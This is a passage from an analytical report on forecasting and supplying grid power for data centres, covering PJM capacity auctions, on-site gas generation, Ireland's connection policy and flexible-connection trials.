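These amounts cover data centres that are already running as well as those PJM expects, so they don't measure the cost of forecasting errors. Part of the $6.3 billion pays for capacity that real customers will use.

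The lower share in July also doesn't mean that data centres matter less than before, because the cap limits how far they can raise the price. If the auction would have cost $10.1 billion without data centres and $29.7 billion with them but without the cap, their share would have been 66%. The 66% is rough because it combines the monitor's estimate with PJM's.

According to RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply would eventually have become tight without data centres, but more slowly, so the market would have had time to respond. PJM likewise blamed the previous auction's shortfall on both surging data centre load and supply-chain problems.

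In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that its errors will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells access to the rebuilt model, so it benefits from the attention. Still, SemiAnalysis and the monitor could both be largely right. The monitor estimates what the auction would have cost under the same rules without data centres, while SemiAnalysis estimates what it would have cost with a better model. Both changes could save the same dollars, so the two estimates can't simply be added.

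### The dispute over the December auction

PJM's next auction, for the year starting in June 2029, is due on 9 December 2026. PJM usually finishes a new forecast in February, so it could set the price two months before learning that it needs less capacity. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, says in a letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), that the current forecast may be materially overstated. Its main example is Exelon's cut in likely projects from 18 to 11 GW.

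By November, state advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports their warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions. Advocates in five states then took the request to FERC. According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM wants to proceed because a delay would be disruptive and the price cap already protects customers.

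A small correction to the forecast might not save any money. In July, PJM bought nearly all the capacity on offer at the maximum price and was still 6.8 GW short. If the forecast had been 1 GW lower, it would probably have bought the same capacity at the same price. In 2025, Exelon expected about 6 GW of load in 2030 from 20 GW of requests. At that ratio, the 7 GW of requests it has since dropped would lower the 2030 forecast by only about 2 GW.

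Removing all data centres would make a much larger difference. Savings in the billions seem plausible, judging by the monitor's figure of $6.3 billion for July. But some of those sites are already drawing power, and someone would still have to secure capacity for them.

### How much should a planner build?

Economists have a standard rule for choosing a quantity before demand is known. Let *u* be the cost of each missing megawatt and *o* the cost of each idle one. If F is the probability that load will be no higher than what the planner has already built for, one more megawatt has a probability F of standing idle and 1 − F of being needed. It is worth building as long as

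(1 − F) × u > F × o,

so the planner should stop when

F = u / (u + o).

If a missing megawatt costs three times as much as an idle one, F is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The planner should then build to the 75th percentile of the forecast, the level that load has a 75% chance of staying at or below.

Suppose new load is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2,000 MW, each idle megawatt of capacity costs $100,000, and each missing megawatt costs $300,000. Building for the average of 1,000 MW gives an expected cost of $100 million. Building 1,500 MW reduces it to $75 million, even though more equipment will probably stand idle.

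People who would bear different costs get different answers from the same forecast. The ratios below are only illustrations:

| Whose costs the planner uses | Cost of a missing MW ÷ cost of an idle MW | Percentile | Amount to build (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that pay for idle equipment and share any power cuts | 3 | 75th | 1,500 |
| Households, if data centres lose power first | 1/3 | 25th | 500 |
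| A utility sure of recovering its costs | 9 | 90th | 1,800 |
| A utility whose regulator may refuse recovery | 1 | 50th | 1,000 |
| A developer who doesn't pay for idle equipment | 19 | 95th | 1,900 |

A utility that earns a regulated return on everything it builds loses little from an idle line, but its executives can lose their jobs over a blackout. For a developer, waiting is the main expense. BNEF's estimate for the Texas pause works out at up to $300,000 per megawatt, while a megawatt of capacity for a year at PJM's capped price costs about $119,000. A developer might therefore be willing to pay for two years of idle capacity to avoid such a delay, though it would prefer that someone else pay.

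PJM's reliability standard implies that power cuts are extremely costly. If one day of shortage in ten years means four hours of cuts, the last megawatt of reserves prevents 0.4 MWh of cuts a year. At $119,000 a year for that megawatt, customers pay nearly $300,000 for each megawatt-hour of cuts they avoid, thousands of times the usual price of electricity.

The rule works only if the forecast's range is realistic. If utilities have already inflated their forecasts with speculative requests, building to the 75th percentile adds a second safety margin. The rule also becomes unstable when projects succeed or fail together. If load has an even chance of being 0 or 3,000 MW, the planner should build nothing when an idle megawatt costs slightly more than a missing one, and all 3,000 MW when it costs slightly less. Building in stages is usually better in that case, because the planner can learn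 whether the projects are real before spending most of the money.

### Do data centres raise other customers' bills?

Large customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so extra sales spread it more thinly. Take a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sales of 10 million MWh, which has to collect $100 per MWh to cover them. A data centre averaging 228 MW would buy another 2 million MWh. If every customer pays the same rate, the result depends on what the utility has to build for it:

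| Yearly cost of new equipment | Fixed cost per MWh if the site opens | Fixed cost per MWh if it never opens |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $92 | $110 |
| $300 million | $108 | $130 |

The data centre lowers other customers' rates if the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year. This is most likely where the grid has spare capacity. Elsewhere, a special tariff can protect other customers by charging the site for the costs it adds. In either case, if the site never opens, everyone else pays more unless the developer has agreed to cover the cost.

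A data centre that pays for all its own equipment can still raise the price of capacity for everyone. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, with a separate auction and 15-year contracts for those that can't. Long contracts would give investors more security but make forecasting errors more expensive. At the capped price, 1,000 MW of unneeded capacity costs about $119 million for one year and $1.8 billion for 15. Under his plan, data centres would bear that risk.

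Recent evidence suggests that bills are rising in PJM's region, though data centres are only part of the reason. Average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17–20% in 2025, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale costs, including energy and capacity, rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had analysed by August. Data centres accounted for 9% of that total, or about $5.1 billion, while the total rose by about $17.9 billion. If that share captures their full effect on prices, data centres explain less than a third of the increase.

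These results don't apply automatically to regions without a capacity auction, where spare network capacity and the terms of the local tariff matter more. Even within PJM, regulators haven't settled how to divide the costs. In July, advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large customers didn't address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In September, PJM postponed a special purchase of capacity to cover its shortfalls after FERC, concerned about how PJM would divide the cost, approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

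## On-site power and flexible computing

A data centre can take less power from the grid by generating some of its own electricity or by doing less computing for a while. Either can help a site connect sooner, but planners then have to predict the behaviour of its generators and software as well as that of its computers.

### The load that reaches the grid

The grid supplies the difference between what a site consumes and what it generates:

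grid load = consumption − own generation.

A data centre that consumes 300 MW and generates 200 MW with its own gas engines takes 100 MW from the grid. If the engines stop and the computers keep running, it takes 300 MW. The utility's meter usually records only what the site takes from the grid, so a rise from 100 to 150 MW could mean that the operator has added servers, which will probably stay for years, or that a 50 MW engine has broken down, which may be fixed in a week.

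How much the utility has to build depends on how much power it has promised the site. If the site may take 300 MW at any time, the utility needs lines and reserves for 300 MW, even though it usually sells only a third of that. The utility can plan for 100 MW if the contract limits the site to that amount and automatic controls enforce the limit, but the operator then has to cut its computing when the engines fail.

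Suppose a region has ten such sites without a limit, and each one's engines are out of service 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the grid load averages 1,200 MW, and 93% of the time it is at or below 1,400 MW. But if all ten sites get gas from the same pipeline and it fails, the load jumps to 3,000 MW. Meter readings from the years before the failure would not show that the load could get that high.

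Operators may also switch their engines off when grid power costs less than the fuel to run them. Fuel costs about $34 per MWh if gas is $4 per million British thermal units and the engine turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Grid power is usually cheap when it is plentiful, so switching to it rarely causes a shortage. But sites with similar engines and gas prices will switch at about the same moment. Mughees and colleagues warn of the same effect among data centres that adjust their computing to electricity prices.

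A site can also disconnect from the grid and run on its own power, which is known as island operation. In Capgemini's survey, 86% of data centre executives called the ability to do this during outages a competitive advantage. A sudden switch to island operation has the same effect on the grid as the emergency transfers in Virginia, so Mughees and colleagues want limits on how fast a site may disconnect and reconnect.

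### Plans for on-site power

According to the Capgemini Research Institute, 29% of data centre executives said their companies already have partnerships for on-site power. Another 39% plan them within one to two years and 8% within three to five years, while 23% have no such plans. Capgemini's summary describes the 29% as companies that have "already deployed" on-site generation, but the chart is about partnerships, and some of those partners may not have built anything yet. A company that built its own generators without a partner might also have answered no.

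Of the 171 executives who answered a separate question, 71% expect power generated on or next to their sites to significantly reduce their reliance on the grid within five years. That fits the 76% who have partnerships or plan them in that period. These figures are shares of executives, and the projects differ greatly in size. Barclays told Capgemini that it is adding solar panels at three of its data centres, while Meta plans to run a site in El Paso, Texas, on more than 800 small gas turbines.

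The IEA found that companies worldwide plan more than 100 GW of gas plants to supply data centres directly, mostly in the United States. It followed 63 of the projects, with a combined capacity of 50 GW, on satellite images:

| Stage | Share of capacity, February 2025 | Share of capacity, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation under way | 1% | 10% |
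| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | About 5% |

Construction sped up over the year, but only about 2.5 GW was complete or nearly complete by year-end. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, enough to serve 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. In the United States, it expects such projects to cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity. The Capgemini Research Institute cites a higher forecast by the research firm Omdia, which expects more than 35 GW of self-generated power by 2030. The IEA's range is more convincing for gas because it is based on identified projects and allows for spare generators, but Omdia may also be counting other sources.

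Most executives could therefore be right about their own companies while the grid still supplies most of the new load. The IEA also concludes that most data centre operators prefer a grid connection.

Some on-site power only postpones grid load. A data centre in Tennessee, the largest so far to use on-site generation as its main source, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection became available. Meta's El Paso site is due to run without the grid for five years from 2027. Developers call this temporary supply *bridging power*. During those years the site draws nothing from the grid, and then it may connect at full size. The utility can use the time to measure how much power the site actually consumes, if the operator shares the data.

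### Why generators need so many spares

Data centres typically aim to have power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. The IEA puts the availability of gas turbines at 85–95% after accounting for breakdowns and maintenance, so a site that relies on them entirely needs spare turbines.

Suppose a 1,000 MW data centre uses 100 MW turbines, each available 90% of the time, and outages are random and independent. The site has enough power whenever at least ten turbines are available:

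| Turbines installed | Chance that at least ten are available | Time without full power each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 5,706 hours |
| 12 | 88.9% | 971 hours |
| 14 | 99.1% | 81 hours |
| 17 | 99.99% | About 55 minutes |

In practice, operators can schedule maintenance for quiet periods and cover short gaps with batteries or diesel generators. The IEA's more detailed calculation also gives 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more of turbine capacity for a 1 GW site. Spare turbines don't protect against a pipeline failure, so the site would need a second fuel or another source of power for that.

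Spare turbines make on-site gas power expensive because they cost nearly as much to own as the turbines that run. The IEA estimates a cost of $180–220 per MWh using American gas, with turbines available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers can pay as little as $60 for grid power in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, on-site gas power costs $190–300, compared with an average industrial price of $150. A developer may still pay more to open sooner, but on-site power may not save time when turbines take five years to arrive.

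A grid connection is the cheapest backup for many sites, which causes the planning problem. An operator with 1,000 MW of turbines and a 1,000 MW connection can avoid buying seven spare turbines. In the example above, it would draw grid power about 65% of the time, but usually only 100 or 200 MW. The utility must still keep equipment ready for the full 1,000 MW, which the site might need only if its gas supply failed. The utility can recover the cost by charging for the capacity it reserves instead of the energy it sells, much as AEP Ohio does with its minimum payments.

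### Ireland's connection policy

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the grid operator EirGrid expects 31% by 2034. In December 2025, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities adopted a policy that requires new data centres to provide generation or storage matching the maximum power they ask to import. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), says the requirement for controllable generation or storage applies from 10 MVA, which is roughly 10 MW for a data centre.

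The Capgemini Research Institute says these plants must be on site and able to meet all of a data centre's needs. The policy also allows them nearby, and it requires them to match the data centre's capacity, which is different from supplying all its energy. For example, a 100 MW battery that stores 200 MWh can power a 100 MW site for only two hours.

The plants must also sell into the wholesale market, which makes them easier to plan for than generators hidden behind a customer's meter. In the earlier example, the operator would see a 300 MW load and a 300 MW power plant separately, so it could tell an engine failure from new servers. Sites have a further incentive to meet the rule because doing so exempts them from mandatory cuts to their demand, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

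Within six years of connecting, data centres must also match at least 80% of their annual consumption with output from new renewable projects in Ireland. A site that draws a steady 100 MW would need about 700,000 MWh of renewable electricity a year, which about 230 MW of wind turbines could supply if they averaged 35% of their maximum output. The match is annual, so the site still needs other power on windless days.

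EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) put the rules into effect in May. The operators also had to publish which parts of the network have spare capacity. All of Dublin is currently constrained, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules*.

The application rules should deter some speculative requests. According to the law firm William Fry, EirGrid won't hold the compulsory first meeting until the planning authority has accepted a valid application for the data centre. Before accepting a connection offer, the developer also needs full planning permission for the generators, and the deadline for challenging that permission in court must have passed. A developer applying in several places would have to prepare a planning application for each, which is much harder than paying several study fees.

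The policy may not survive a legal challenge. In November 2026, the regulator was defending it in the High Court against a claim that it breaches Ireland's climate law. The regulator argued that its primary role is to protect the security of electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

On-site gas generators also move part of the risk to the gas network. In The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026), the regulator warns that data centre growth will make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. It found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes.

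Ireland is therefore offering data centres cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. This protects homes from a gas shortage, but if the interrupted sites then switch to the electricity grid, they add demand on one of the coldest days of the year, when other demand is high and gas power stations may also be short of fuel. The gas and electricity network operators need to agree in advance what those sites will do.

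### PJM and other bring-your-own-generation plans

PJM, which failed to buy enough capacity in its July auction, has proposed a softer version of the same idea. The Capgemini Research Institute reports that under PJM's plan, unveiled in early 2026, new large customers would either bring new generation to the grid or limit their electricity use at peak times.

In practice, many would have to start with the second option. A gas turbine takes so much longer to arrive than a data centre takes to build that a developer who orders both today would run the data centre for three years or more before its power plant is ready. If PJM lets that developer rely on the future plant and connect without limits, other customers bear the risk that the plant is late. It is unclear how much of this gap other new plants will fill, because the federal regulator has only partially approved PJM's special capacity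 purchase.

South Korea requires large data centres to generate 2% of the power they use at first, rising to 20% by 2040. At 2%, a 300 MW site would need only 6 MW of generation, which hardly changes its load on the grid.

### Flexible connections

Utilities usually plan as if a new customer might draw its full power in the hour when the grid is busiest. With a *flexible connection*, the customer agrees to cut its load when the grid is short of capacity, so the utility can drop that assumption and connect it sooner.

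Suppose a developer wants 500 MW, but the local line has only 400 MW to spare in its busiest hours. Under ordinary rules, the developer waits for a new line. With a flexible connection, the developer gets 400 MW at all times and another 100 MW whenever the line has room. If the line is full for 80 hours a year, the site loses at most 8,000 of a possible 4.38 million MWh, or 0.18%.

Camus Energy, which sells software for arranging such connections, told Capgemini that new data centres often wait five to seven years, while the grid is under strain for fewer than 100 hours a year. The IEA also recommends that operators consider such connections.

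The main benefit for planners is that an enforceable limit replaces an uncertain forecast. The utility doesn't need to know whether the site would otherwise draw 420 or 500 MW in the peak hour, because it can draw no more than 400. If the developer cancels, nobody has paid for an unused line. A utility could hardly justify skipping the upgrade if the cuts depended on a phone call to the control room, and Mughees and colleagues stress that they must be automatic, verifiable and fast enough to help.

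The uncertainty remains, though, and some of it moves to the data centre. If more homes get heat pumps or another data centre connects to the same line, cuts could rise from 80 hours to 300. Developers will want the contract to cap those hours, and the utility must then forecast well enough to stay below the cap.

### Duke University's estimate

The best-known estimate of how much flexible load the US grid could take is *Rethinking Load Growth*, by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025). They studied 22 regional power systems that cover about 95% of US peak demand. For each one, they took past hourly load, added a constant new load, and assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever the total exceeded the system's previous seasonal peak. The share of their energy that the new customers lose over a year is

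Σ max(0, D + N − P) / (8,760 × N),

where D is the existing load in each hour, N is the new load and P is the previous peak. The researchers then increased N until the share reached a chosen limit:

| Share of yearly energy that new customers give up | New load the systems could take |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A limit of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year with the new sites completely off. The sites would usually need only partial cuts, which the researchers found would be spread over about 85 hours a year on average. The average cut in those hours would be roughly a quarter of the new load.

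The method relies on utilities having spare capacity outside the few extreme hours they build for. But it assumes power can flow freely within each regional system. Mughees and colleagues point out that a regional surplus doesn't prove the grid can supply a large campus in a particular place. The power lines into central Ohio, for example, are full.

The previous peak is also an imperfect limit. Power companies shut plants for maintenance in spring and autumn, so a system that supplied 100 GW in August may not be able to in April. Some plants that served past peaks have since closed, and ordinary demand growth is using up spare capacity. The estimate leaves out limits on how fast plants can start and change their output.

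Norris and colleagues present the figures as a first estimate of what is possible, and the figures are useful for showing that a small amount of flexibility can avoid a lot of construction. A utility still has to study the particular line. 76 GW is much too optimistic as a forecast of what will connect on flexible terms, because it would require every new customer to agree to the cuts and carry them out.

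### What field trials have shown

Emerald AI, an NVIDIA-backed start-up, tested its software in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during high demand on the local grid. Users had sorted their jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. The software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs and left the urgent ones alone, and the company reported that all the jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits.

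This is good evidence that the method works, but the trial was small. Its 256 GPUs would draw less than 0.5 MW at the ratio of chips to megawatts in Meta's 150 MW data centre. A commercial site can be hundreds of times larger. If it runs one huge training job, there may be nothing less urgent to pause, in which case the operator has to slow the whole job.

Cutting a chip's power can reduce its performance by a smaller percentage, because chips run more efficiently below full power. Meta's power cap freed enough power for 25% more chips and raised the site's total computing by about 10%. If Meta used all of that power for GPUs, a 20% cut in each chip's power reduced its performance by about 12%.

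In Britain, National Grid has partnered with Emerald AI to demonstrate flexible data centres on its transmission network. Emerald AI's Ethan Tiao told Capgemini that cutting demand in a limited number of peak hours could free up significantly more of the existing grid. Dina (2026) reports in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion.

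In September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which promotes data centres that adjust their load to the grid (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Emerald AI's Sivaram (2026) writes in *Data centers can be good citizens* that the alliance has 18 members. In *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, NVIDIA's Parker (2026) says data centres can adjust their load by moving computing work, discharging batteries and running generators, among other methods. The founders all gain if data centres connect sooner, so the alliance is better evidence of their interest than of how well the technology works at full scale.

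Trials also need to measure demand after a cut. Mughees and colleagues warn that postponed work may all resume at once. If 100 sites that normally draw 80 MW each drop to 60 MW for three hours and then run at 100 MW to catch up, the grid gets 2 GW of relief, followed by a 4 GW jump. Grid operators can avoid this by telling sites to resume work at different times.

### Do the incentives outweigh the risks?

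Cameron McInnes, the head of engineering at Barclays, told Capgemini that the payments for cutting demand are often smaller than the operational and reputational risks. The Capgemini Research Institute cites downtime costs of up to $9,000 a minute. At the capped price in PJM's latest auction, a data centre that promised to cut 2 MW would earn about $237,000 a year, and 26 minutes of downtime at that rate would cost as much. A planned reduction is much less dangerous than an outage, but the payment is so small that even a slight risk of a mistake may outweigh it for a bank.

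An AI company has a different reason to take part. Suppose a 100 MW site has 55,000 GPUs, each earning $2 an hour, and gives up a quarter of its computing for 85 hours a year:

- The lost computing is worth about $2.3 million.
- PJM's capacity payment for the 25 MW would be about $3 million.
- Opening a year earlier would bring in about $960 million of revenue, before costs.

The payment barely covers the lost computing, but a faster connection is worth hundreds of times as much. Developers waiting for a connection therefore have a much stronger incentive to be flexible than existing data centres do, which may be why so much of the discussion is about new sites.

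Shalabh Jhalawad of Amazon Web Services (AWS) raised a different objection, telling Capgemini that data centre load isn't flexible by design and that AWS can't shift many core cloud services without affecting customers. Emerald AI and Camus Energy reply that only part of the work has to move, and only for a few hours. Training runs can slow down, and batteries or generators can power the services that have to keep running normally.

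Jhalawad is probably right about ordinary cloud services, and his objection also applies to much of inference. Mughees and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to postpone a request when a user is waiting for the answer, although a company with several sites can send some of these requests to another region. If inference makes up a growing share of AI computing, as the IEA and Capgemini expect, a smaller share of the load may be flexible. AI agents that work in the background could partly offset this if their users can wait.

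When a data centre can't shift its computing, its flexibility comes from on-site power. The Capgemini Research Institute says most data centres already provide flexibility this way. That flexibility may be only as reliable as the site's generators and their fuel supply. Running a diesel generator during a heatwave also adds to local air pollution.

### From programmes to contracts

Half of the electricity executives in Capgemini's survey said their companies are designing programmes to pay data centres to reduce demand, and 75% said these partnerships need to become more agile. Among data centre executives, 26% said their companies provide energy storage to the grid, and 22% said they take part in *virtual power plants*, which combine many customers' batteries, generators and flexible demand.

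These percentages cannot be converted into megawatts, and a programme still being designed may have no customers. In August 2025, however, Google announced contracts with two US utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning load when their grids are strained. Data centre companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

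Even a contract stated in megawatts can exaggerate the relief the grid will get. An Electric Power Research Institute study cited by the IEA found that very large data centres use 75% of their connected capacity on average. If a site with a 100 MW connection normally draws 75 MW, a promise to stay below 75 MW in an emergency provides almost no relief on a typical day. It still helps a planner who would otherwise reserve the full 100 MW. A grid operator managing a heatwave needs to know how far below its usual load the site will go, and for how long.
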